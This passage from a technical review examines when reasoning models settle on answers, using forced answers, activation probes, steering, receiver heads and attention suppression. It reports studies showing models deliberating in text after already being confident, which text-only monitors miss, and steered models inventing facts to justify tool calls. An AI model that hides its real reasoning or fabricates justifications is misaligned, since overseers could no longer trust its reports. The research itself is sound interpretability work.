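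More importantly, they dropped every trace whose question the model answered correctly without reasoning, which removes most cases where the answer was available from the start. They also dropped every trace in which reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The remaining traces show how confidence rises when the increase is large, but they cannot show how often such increases happen.

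They also discarded traces in which two different answers began with the same token. If the final answer is 49 and the model is about to write 420, a high probability for "4" looks like confidence in 49. This filter removed about 9% of traces overall, but 57% of gemma's 90 traces on AIME 2025, so gemma's position on that benchmark is based on few traces.

### Corrupting the numbers

If the answer is fixed at the boundary, damage to the text before it should matter more than damage after it. Scalena and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025. They changed a random share of the numbers, moving each up or down by 1 to 5, and forced an answer from the damaged text.

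| Numbers changed | Answer survives damage before the boundary | Answer survives damage after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The two conditions keep different amounts of text. When Scalena and colleagues damaged the earlier part, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had only the damaged text to work from. When they damaged the later part, they kept the earlier part intact, and that part was already enough to produce the answer. This difference would produce a gap even if the later text, left in place, could have corrected errors in the earlier text. A fairer comparison would keep the full trace in both conditions and damage an equal number of figures on each side of the boundary.

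The results for later damage also count against the claim that the later text has little or no effect. When half the numbers in that text were changed, the forced answer changed in 28% of runs, even though the intact first part was sufficient by itself. The model evidently still uses the later text when it answers. In an ordinary trace that text agrees with the answer, so removing it makes no difference, but altering it to contradict the answer sometimes does.

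### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in two larger models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from a partial trace: the forced answer; a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts the answer from the model's internal activations; and a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the text and could reply that the text did not yet indicate an answer.

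Boppana and colleagues evaluated the probes on 528 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly require recall, and 157 from GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the first steps, long before the monitor could identify the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually together.

They call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in the text without revealing that it is already confident. To measure this, they compared how fast accuracy rises for the monitor and for the other two methods. They divided the trace into 5% bins and averaged the absolute difference between the slopes across the bins.

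| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the rate differs greatly between benchmarks. For GPT-OSS, the rate on GPQA-Diamond is still more than half the rate on MMLU-Redux, so the effect persists on hard questions. The rate compares slopes, so it would be zero even if the probe stayed ahead of the monitor by the same margin throughout.

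The effect of a question's difficulty seems to depend on the model's ability. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its output). The probe's accuracy on the 1.5-billion-parameter model started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace, although the full model's answers to the same kind of question could be decoded almost at once.

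The gradual curves on GPQA-Diamond are averages over questions, so they could be consistent with the sharp boundaries that Scalena and colleagues found on the same benchmark. If individual traces jump at different positions, averaging them could produce a gradual curve.

The two groups also disagree about what determines the timing. Boppana and colleagues emphasise question difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues find that model family matters more. They probably disagree partly because they chose different traces. Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model could answer without reasoning, which are the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues saw early confidence.

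### Do "wait" and "aha" mark a change of mind?

Sentences such as "Wait, that can't be right" are a natural place to look for turning points. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark backtracking, sudden realizations, and reconsiderations in the text, then compared these "inflection points" with the probe's confidence.

The probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU questions. Inflection points made up 2.0% of steps in these responses and 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that inflection points tend to express real uncertainty. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that inflection points appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. The data do not support this, because the rate in the less confident responses was only a little more than twice as high. Those responses also need not contain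 a shift, since the model could have been moderately unsure throughout.

The timing within a response is even less clear. Boppana and colleagues counted a belief shift when the probability of the leading answer changed by 20% between two steps, and checked whether inflection points occurred within ten steps before or after such shifts. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as elsewhere, so the model's answer may have changed before the text reflected it. This relationship disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, inflection points tended to come before shifts on both benchmarks. Changing the window or the threshold altered the results considerably, and Boppana and colleagues draw no general conclusion about which comes first.

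Single cases can still look convincing. In one, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence reached 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model brought up a difference between the two versions, and the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

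Scalena and colleagues counted sentences that open with words such as "wait", "but" or "check", and found them about as common after the commitment boundary as before it in all three models. If these words marked changes of answer, they should be more common before the boundary. "Wait" is therefore weak evidence that the answer is still open, even if the model writes it more often when it is unsure.

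### Answers that a model gives only because it must

An experiment on addition shows that the forced answer, used so far to measure what the model would conclude, can be misleading. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested three successive training checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model that writes out its working in ordinary text. Each checkpoint solved the same 77 problems with four- or six-digit numbers, which produced 231 traces. Each then gave forced answers at the natural breaks in all 231 traces, including those written by the other two.

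Among traces that ended correctly, the models' forced answers were often right straight after the question, mostly wrong a few lines into the working, and right again only near the end. Dalton warns against concluding that the models had forgotten the sum, because partial results already in the working, such as the digit for one column, can bias a forced answer towards them even while the model still has enough information for the full sum.

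Dalton counts a trace as stably committed from the first break after which every forced answer is correct. Halfway through, between 0 and 18.8% of traces were committed, depending on the length of the numbers, the checkpoint that wrote the trace and the one that read it. The range was 0 to 44.4% at 80% of the way through and 40.0% to 84.4% at the end. These shares are low partly because a trace that leads to a wrong sum never counts as committed.

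Scalena and colleagues dropped the traces that begin with a correct forced answer, so a U-shaped curve could hardly appear in their data. The sharp rises they found may therefore be the same event as Dalton's late recoveries, seen without the earlier part of the curve.

The answer a model gives partway through a trace also depends on how the request is worded. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, cut traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B on three mathematics benchmarks and asked for the answer in two different wordings at each cut. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Over all 46,360 cuts, they produced correct answers almost equally often, so neither wording was simply worse. The early disagreement suggests that the models often had not yet settled on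 an answer, right or wrong, since both wordings should have produced the same answer if they had.

A model can also repeat an answer without having settled on it. Mo and colleagues examined 1,500 traces from the 7B model on MATH-500, three for each problem, and forced an answer every 64 tokens. In 736 traces, the model gave the same answer three times in a row and later abandoned it; 84.2% of those traces still ended correctly. On one problem, the model gave 37 for ten forced answers in a row before the trace reached the correct answer, 46. Two annotators also studied 134 cases in which the forced answers had agreed on a wrong value. They judged that the model had settled on that value in only about a quarter of the cases, and that in most of the rest it had not converged on anything and the repeated answer was a placeholder. Mo and colleagues therefore reject agreement between forced answers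 as a signal for stopping a model early.

### One trace, several dates

Part of the disagreement about timing comes from differing definitions. For example, an invented ten-sentence trace on a yes-or-no question ends in the correct answer, yes. The probability that a forced answer is yes changes as follows.

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
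| Probability of yes | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

*Drop the Act* (2026) places commitment at the first prefix whose forced answer is correct. Here that is sentence 2, where yes first passes 0.50. Under this definition, every later step counts as performative, even though the preferred answer goes back to no at sentence 3.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) defines commitment as the point after which the preferred choice never changes, which here is sentence 5. Dalton's rule also gives sentence 5, because the answer is correct. The commitment boundary is at sentence 7, because the largest single rise, from 0.65 to 0.87, occurs there.

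Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, require both stability and a minimum confidence. They do not interrupt the model with a request. At each token t they compute how probable it would be for the model to continue with a phrase that states yes, and with one that states no. The difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities is

δₜ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no),

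and the answer it favours is aₜ. With a* for the answer the model eventually gives, and "onset" for the first token at which a reader could tell what that answer is, the commitment time is

min { t < onset : aₜ = a*, |δₜ| ≥ γ, and aₛ = a* for every s from t up to onset }.

Zhang and colleagues set γ to 2, a confidence of about 88%, which the invented trace reaches at sentence 8. With the same probabilities, the point of commitment can therefore be sentence 2, 5, 7 or 8, depending on the criterion.

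In their own experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to write a short fixed-format response before its verdict. When the question was whether the sum of four numbers is even, the model's preference settled 17 to 20 tokens before the answer became readable, roughly 60% of the way to that point. When the question was whether one sum is larger than another, the preference settled 31 tokens before the answer became readable, out of about 37, so almost at the start. The experiment used 96 responses for each of three versions of the first question and 64 for the second. Commitment is defined relative to the model's own answer, so a response can commit to a wrong one. The definition also depends on the chosen phrases. In a stricter repetition with cleaner output, the preference still settled before the answer became readable, but by fewer tokens.

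When answers are noisy, a rule that dates commitment by the first correct answer tends to place it too early. A model that guesses independently among four options at each cut has a 76% chance of hitting the correct one within the first five cuts. Noise has the opposite effect on a rule based on the last change, because one stray answer near the end moves the date there, and more frequent cuts give more chances for a stray answer.

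The point at which a model settles on an answer doesn't show how often its preference changed beforehand. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the agents' preferred action settled at a median of 49% of the way through the trace, after changing 6.0 times on average. Their preferences became more stable over time, as the chance of a change at the next cut fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the trace to 1.9% in the last.

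### A jump without a decision

Even a sharp and permanent jump in the forced answer may not be the moment when the model decides. Suppose a model is asked how many seats are in use in a theatre that has 349 rows of 286 seats, with two rows closed. Its only common mistake is to forget the closed rows. The percentages below are invented, but the mechanism is ordinary.

| Latest sentence in the prefix | Forced answer is 99,242 | Rollouts that end in 99,242 |
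|---|---|---|
| None (question only) | 1% | 70% |
| 1. The theatre has 349 rows of 286 seats. | 1% | 70% |
| 2. Two rows are closed, so 347 remain. | 2% | 98% |
| 3. 347 × 286 = 347 × 200 + 347 × 80 + 347 × 6. | 3% | 98% |
| 4. That is 69,400 + 27,760 + 2,082 = 99,242. | 99% | 100% |

The forced answer jumps by 96 percentage points at sentence 4 because the product first appears there. This jump makes sentence 4 the commitment boundary, but that sentence's advantage is only 0.02, which corresponds to the small risk of an error in the addition. Sentence 2, where the model takes the closed rows into account, has an advantage of 0.28 but hardly moves the forced answer.

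Scalena and colleagues' filters do not rule out such cases. They might discard this trace, because 99,814, the answer for a theatre with no closed rows, begins with the same digits as 99,242. A similar problem whose wrong answers begin differently would pass if the model cannot answer it without reasoning and its confidence rises by at least 0.5. By contrast, Bogdan and colleagues exclude any sentence after the point where more than 98% of resamples give the same answer. A jump like the one at sentence 4 would fall at the end of the text they analyse, or beyond it.

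Their traces suggest that the case is common, since calculations ranked first only when the answer was forced. But Du and colleagues find both sudden and gradual climbs when they resample, so some jumps in the forced answer probably coincide with a change in the answer the trace is likely to reach.

Scalena and colleagues did not sample rollouts from their prefixes, and they list sampling-based versions of the method as future work. We therefore don't know how many of the 3,119 jumps were decisions and how many were final calculations. Two batches of rollouts per trace, one from just before the boundary and one from just after, would distinguish them. If both batches reach the final answer equally often, the sentence at the boundary only carried out what earlier text, or the question itself, had already made nearly certain.

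## Is the decision sometimes made before the reasoning starts?

Researchers use two methods to find cases where the question alone makes the model's answer nearly certain. They examine the model's internal state just before it writes the first word of reasoning, or they make it answer without reasoning and compare that answer with the ones it gives after reasoning.

### Reading the choice in advance

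Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a model's choice between calling a tool, such as a weather service, and replying without one. They tested two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. In When2Call, the right response may be a tool call, a direct answer, a request for missing information or an admission that no tool can help. BFCL mixes requests that fit an available tool with requests that fit none.

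They recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally at each token) for each example and trained a linear probe to predict from them whether the model would call a tool. They scored the probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen example in which the model called a tool than to a randomly chosen example in which it did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

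Before the first reasoning token, the probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. It dropped at about 5% of the way through the trace, then rose close to 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the trace matched its prediction at the end in over 80% of examples.

Before the first token, the model's internal state depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every trace from that prompt. At best, the probe can recover the value of the bare question, V₀, which here is the probability of a tool call. Suppose a model calls a tool 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 10% of the time on the other half. A probe that recovered these probabilities perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.90, but one trace in ten would end in the less likely choice. The expected sum of squared changes in value would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, more than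 a third of the maximum. An AUROC of 0.90 therefore shows a strong early leaning, but some cases could still be decided during the trace.

Models also lean early toward refusing or complying with a request. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) used a model's activations at the first token of the trace to predict whether it would refuse. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95 across Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They also drew 32 responses to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without. The more common outcome, refusal or compliance, was the same in both sets for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or benign.

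Other choices depend much more on the trace. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether to speak. In a test with 400 cases, the model without reasoning spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, it spoke at 23.2% of them, but it also missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6%. Probes could read the decision only once the trace was under way.

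### Steering the choice

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore tried to change the choice by changing the activations, a method called steering. They averaged the activations just before the first reasoning token over examples that led to a tool call (μ₊) and over examples that did not (μ₋). They then added a multiple of the difference to the activation h at one layer:

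h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋).

A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative α pushes it away from one. The table shows the share of choices that flipped under the strongest push, with 100 new examples for each direction.

| Model and benchmark | Pushed away from a tool call | Pushed towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
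| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The abstract gives the range of flip rates as 7% to 79%, although the lowest rate at this strength is 11%. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no choices, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the flips.

In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model responds that it cannot play music. With steering, its output still mentions the mismatch between the request and the tool, but gives setting the volume to 100 as the correct action.

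Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models classify how steering had changed each trace. When they pushed Qwen3-4B towards a tool call on When2Call, the two judges agreed on 58 of the flipped cases. In 53 of these, the model invented facts, default values or user intentions to justify the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it. When pushed away from a tool call, the model hedged more often than it invented. For example, when asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, it expressed doubt about whether it also needed the state, then asked the user for more information instead of searching.

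Esakkiraja and colleagues kept pushing at every token the model wrote, so these experiments do not isolate the choice that existed before the trace. Under the strongest push towards a tool call on When2Call, Qwen3-4B changed its decision 62% of the time when it reasoned and 29% when it answered directly. If the choice had been complete before the first word, reasoning should have made little difference. The push probably also affected the decision through the reasoning text, which gave it hundreds more tokens to act on.

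Steered traces also don't show how often a model rationalises without steering. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) provides preliminary evidence on this from one open-weight model. The model's traces sometimes mention the premise that should settle the question, but the answer still follows a superficial cue.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran similar experiments on five small instruction-tuned models that were not trained as reasoning models. Each of the four yes-or-no tasks had 500 test questions. Before the models began reasoning, probes reached an AUROC of about 0.99 or more on the tasks of spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour. On logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped most, they reached only 0.69 to 0.88.

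Cox and colleagues also showed that a model can have an answer before it starts reasoning and still change it. On the anachronism task, they took 50 correct responses from each model and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed the answer in 2% to 14% of cases. When they instead inserted reasoning with a subtle error, the answer changed in 52% to 78% of cases.

Steering flipped these models' answers more often than random pushes of the same size did. It had a negligible effect on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, even for anachronisms, where the early probe still scored above 0.9. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models depend more on their traces. The steering method may also be a poor fit for GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, which processes each token with only some of its parts. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering tests because it needs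 a different technique.

### How often does the answer change during the trace?

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports that Qwen3-4B, when forced to answer before any reasoning and again at points during it, changed its answer in only 32% of traces. The model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The results differ greatly between tasks. The table counts a change only if the new answer lasted for several sentences.

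| Task for Qwen3-4B | Traces | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one tool from a list | 1,000 | 98.8% | 856 |
| Answer a multiple-choice question | 1,000 | 67.0% | 867 |
| Write a search query | 1,000 | 63.0% | 107 |
| Solve a problem with a numeric answer | 500 | 23.5% | 1,193 |

The title fits tool selection well, but the answer changed at least once in about three-quarters of the numeric traces. Stopping before any reasoning lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points on the numeric problems and by 15 on the multiple-choice questions. Still, much of the later text was unnecessary for the answer. Using a probe trained to detect when the answer had stopped changing cut about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by roughly two points.

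An answer that never changes can also be a wrong guess that the model never corrects. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, 48.9% of traces kept the same answer throughout, but only 5.2% of all answers were correct, so at least 89% of the unchanging answers were wrong. By contrast, when Boppana and colleagues' probe was confident throughout a DeepSeek-R1 response, the question usually required recall, and the model may well have known the answer from the start.

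### The first word as a fork

Sometimes the question leaves the outcome open, and the first word of the trace strongly influences it. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, found this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Both had learned from a mixture of texts that solve a problem straight through and texts that check and backtrack.

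Nguyen and colleagues forced the traces to begin with different words. After "Okay" or "Alright", the models backtracked, wrote much longer traces and did better on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME problems than after "Let" or "To". The best opening depended on the question. For arithmetic in unusual bases, such as 6 + 3 in base 7, "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%. For questions about capital cities, the shorter reasoning that followed "To" worked better, although the models tended to reason at length by default.

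They call such a point a "fork in the road", meaning that several continuations are viable and the text so far doesn't contain enough information to choose between them. On the value curve, a fork at the first word is a pivotal step at the start of the trace. It differs from a decision made in advance because the outcome stays open until the model samples that word. Its importance in ordinary use depends on how often the model varies its opening. If a model always begins with "Okay", the first word has an advantage of zero, even if forcing the model to begin with "To" would greatly change the result.

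Refusals do not seem to depend on such a fork. When Ri and colleagues trained a probe on only the text of the first token, it predicted the outcome at close to chance for most of the models, even though the activations at that token predicted it well.

### Predicting success or measuring difficulty?

Some researchers have reported that probes on a model's early activations can also predict whether an attempt will succeed. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) argues that these probes may detect only how hard the problem is. Models solve easy problems more often than hard ones, so a score that ranks problems by difficulty will predict success fairly well even if it contains no information about the particular attempt.

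AUROC compares pairs of attempts, one successful and one failed. Both can come from the same problem or from different ones. If λ is the share of pairs from the same problem, then

AUROC(pooled) = λ × AUROC(within problems) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between problems).

A score that depends only on the problem is the same for every attempt at that problem, so its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. A study with only one attempt per problem has no within-problem pairs (λ = 0), so even a very high AUROC cannot show that the probe detects anything about the attempt beyond which problem it addresses.

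Bulut tested how well difficulty alone predicts success, using 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 attempts at 91,573 mathematics problems. Each attempt's outcome was predicted from the pass rate of the other attempts at the same problem, though 92% of problems had only one other attempt. Without using the attempt's own trace, this method reached an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that earlier studies had reported for probes.

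Bulut then reconstructed one of the published probes for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using 128 MATH problems with 256 attempts each. Four tokens into the trace, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 on a sample of 1,024 attempts. Only 22 problems had enough successes and failures for a within-problem test. In that test, which covered 5,632 attempts, the probe scored 0.496 (confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527). It was also indistinguishable from chance at nine later positions, up to 512 tokens.

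*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its probes use activations from before the model writes anything, and they predict how difficult people find a problem (rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87) better than they predict the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64).

Some problems show early signs of failure. When Bulut trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, three of the probes reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. In two of these problems, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. The opening words may have determined whether the model reasoned in those two cases, though Bulut did not test this by changing them.

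A pre-registered test on two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, is also consistent with early tokens carrying some information. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens to a difficulty baseline raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. However, the test used only 17 problems, and the confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.054 to a gain of 0.167.

Bulut's results undermine the claim that early activations reveal whether a particular attempt will succeed, but not the claim that a model's action is often predictable before it reasons. If a prompt makes a tool call nearly certain, a probe that predicts the call from the prompt alone is evidence for the second claim.

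The tool-calling probes have a related problem, however. In BFCL, the requests that should not lead to a call are those that no available tool fits, so a probe could detect this mismatch before the model has drawn any conclusion from it. The steering results make it less likely that this fully explains the probe results, because steering along a direction computed from the same early activations also changes what the model does.

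Activation directions that predict successful reasoning have been less useful for steering. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle that requires search and backtracking. Early activations predicted better than chance whether the model would find a correct solution, but steering along the directions they found did not consistently improve its reasoning. Steering can trigger a single action such as a tool call, but a single direction may not be able to supply the series of correct steps needed to solve a puzzle, since those steps differ from one puzzle to the next.

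## Does later reasoning attend to a few earlier sentences?

In the models discussed here, attention is the only route by which an earlier token can affect the computation at a later one. A model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads. At every token, each head gives the tokens so far weights that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted sum

output = Σ pⱼvⱼ,

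where pⱼ is the weight on token j and vⱼ is a list of numbers (a vector) computed from that token. Different heads learn to look for different things. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the main model in *Thought Anchors*, has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads in all.

If a few sentences direct the rest of a trace, later text might attend to them heavily. Bogdan and colleagues therefore looked for "receiver heads", attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences. They scored each head as follows.

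1. Average the head's weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences, which turns the token-by-token weights into a sentence-by-sentence table.
2. For each sentence, average the attention it gets from sentences at least four places later. This leaves out the nearest text.
3. Calculate the kurtosis (peakedness) of these averages within each trace, then average it over the 20 traces.

With aⱼ for the attention that sentence j receives and ā for the mean over all sentences, the kurtosis is

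K = mean of (aⱼ − ā)⁴ / [mean of (aⱼ − ā)²]².

If one sentence in a 100-sentence trace receives one unit of attention and the rest receive none, the kurtosis K is about 98. It falls to about 18 if five sentences receive one unit each, and to about 1 if fifty do. But kurtosis doesn't depend on how large the differences in attention are. A head that gives one sentence 1% more attention than each of the other 99 also scores 98, so a head can score high while still attending to most of the trace. The plotted weights of the highest-scoring heads do show prominent spikes.

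Heads' kurtosis scores are fairly stable across problems, with a correlation of r = 0.67 between scores on one half of the problems and scores on the other. The 16 top-scoring heads also tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But randomly chosen heads reached 0.45, so much of this agreement is common to heads in general.

Some of this pattern may come from a sentence's position. A late sentence shares attention with more earlier text, which lowers its score, but is also closer on average to the text that follows it, which raises the score. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (2026) reports a strong position effect in search agents, which attend mainly to their recent reasoning, partly to their earliest reasoning, and very little to the reasoning in between. In exploratory checks, Bogdan and colleagues found no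 sign that position invalidates their results, but they corrected for it only by leaving out nearby sentences.

Receiver heads attend most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and little to calculations. The same three categories received the most attention in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where Bogdan and colleagues used the top 64 heads because the differences were clearer than with 16. Plans and expressions of uncertainty also score high on counterfactual importance, the resampling measure. Self-checks score low on that measure, perhaps because later text refers back to a check even when the check did not change the answer.

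*How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the answer a model writes after its reasoning trace. In 100 correctly solved GSM8K problems, the answer tokens repeatedly attended to a small set of steps, including plans, reflections and conclusions.

### Does a high attention weight mean influence?

Well before reasoning models existed, researchers disputed whether attention weights show which tokens matter to a prediction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes two challenges from 2019. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing tokens with high weights often made little difference, while removing tokens with low weights sometimes ruined the result.

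The formula for a head's output helps explain such findings. An attention weight of 0.9 on a vector close to zero contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a large one. After the first layer, each token's vector also contains information from earlier tokens, so a head that attends to sentence 40 may be picking up information from sentence 13.

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether receiver heads matter by switching them off. They chose 32 MATH problems that the model solved between 10% and 90% of the time and ran the model 16 times on each. As a control, they switched off an equal number of other heads in the same layers.

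| Heads switched off | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Switching off 128 heads of either kind had no significant effect, and at 256 the confidence intervals for the two groups overlap widely. The difference at 512 is significant (p = 0.02), but that is more than a quarter of the model's heads. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long traces give a damaged model many chances to correct its errors.

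*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), which uses the small model GPT-2, recommends matched controls and test data not used to select the heads. Bogdan and colleagues matched their controls by layer, but they do not report whether the 32 problems exclude the ten they used to identify the heads. The method of removal can also matter. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), replacing heads' outputs with an average lowered accuracy from about 60 to about 50, whether the heads were linked to reasoning or to the base model. Bogdan and colleagues' ten-point gap is therefore modest evidence that receiver heads matter more than their neighbours. It cannot show that they matter because of the sentences they attend to, since switching off a head removes everything it does.

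It is also unclear whether models learn this kind of attention from reasoning training. When Bogdan and colleagues gave the same traces to the base version of Qwen-14B, the highest-scoring sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model. They found no such difference for Llama-8B, and they call the conclusion somewhat tenuous.

Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) give further reason for doubt in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and an ordinary language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the same 128 traces on MATH problems, and ranked the sentences by the attention they received from each model's receiver heads. The two rankings correlated at 0.70 before the Llama model had trained on any of the DeepSeek model's traces, and training raised this only to 0.78. Most of the ranking therefore seems to depend on the text, either its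 content or the positions of its sentences.

### Hiding one sentence from the rest

In attention suppression, Bogdan and colleagues keep the text of the trace fixed and block attention to one sentence in every layer and head. Write pₜ for the model's usual prediction at a later token t and qₜ for its prediction with sentence i hidden. The effect of sentence i on sentence j is

effect(i → j) = mean of ln D(pₜ, qₜ) over the tokens t in sentence j,

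where D is the KL divergence. The method needs only one pass over the text for each hidden sentence and one for comparison, so it is far cheaper than resampling.

The logarithm affects which links look strong, because it can obscure a large effect on one decisive token. Suppose hiding one sentence changes a single number in a ten-token line, with a divergence of 5 at that number and 0.001 at the other nine tokens, while hiding another sentence produces a divergence of 0.01 at all ten. The plain average is about fifty times higher in the first case, but the average logarithm is higher in the second (−4.6 against −6.1). *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* notes that Bogdan and colleagues' published code omits the logarithm, and finds that this version works better.

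Because later sentences stay as they were, suppression misses effects that depend on the model writing something else in between, which resampling includes.

Resampling, receiver heads and suppression highlight partly different sentences in the problem about the base-16 number 66666. Resampling singles out sentence 13, the proposal to convert the number to decimal. Bogdan and colleagues give sentences 20, 34, 42, 46, 59 and 64 as examples that receive high attention from receiver heads. These include the start of the calculation, the formula for counting bits, and the conflict with the earlier answer. Suppression links sentence 12, the decision to check the first answer, to the discrepancy at 43 and its explanation at 66, and links the decimal result at 32 to later checks at 46 and 59.

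Sentence 13 is in neither set of examples. By sentence 19, the model has written out the sum it needs to calculate, so it can continue from there without returning to the proposal. A sentence can change the outcome by starting a line of work and still be of little direct use to the text that follows.

### How much agreement is a correlation of 0.20?

Across the 20 traces, the effects measured by suppression and by resampling had an average rank correlation of 0.20, and the correlation was positive in 19 traces. For pairs of sentences fewer than five places apart, it rose to 0.34. A sentence's receiver-head score correlated with its average effect on distant later sentences, at 0.22 when that effect was measured by resampling and 0.19 when it was measured by suppression.

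Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a correlation of 0.20 means that the methods agree on which of two randomly chosen links is stronger about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A correlation of 0.34 raises this to about 62%. The methods are related, but a list of high-attention sentences is a poor substitute for resampling when someone wants to find the turning point of a particular trace.

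Bogdan and colleagues argue that the correlations are substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and that resampling is noisy. But even if half the variation in the resampling scores were noise, removing it would raise a correlation of 0.20 to about 0.28, which is still low.

Distance could instead inflate the correlation, because both kinds of effect tend to be stronger between neighbouring sentences. They would then correlate positively even if the methods disagreed about which sentences matter at a given distance. Comparing only nearby pairs does not remove this problem, because influence can fall sharply within the first few steps. A related bias is that earlier sentences have more text after them to affect. *OBC-Prune* (2026), which uses attention suppression to weight sentences when shrinking a reasoning model, subtracts that advantage from their scores.

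Even a high correlation would not show whether influence is concentrated in a few sentences or spread across many. Two methods could rank every link in a trace identically whether one sentence has nearly all the influence or fifty sentences have almost equal shares.

### Information in two places

When a trace contains the same information twice, hiding either sentence alone changes nothing, so both appear unimportant.

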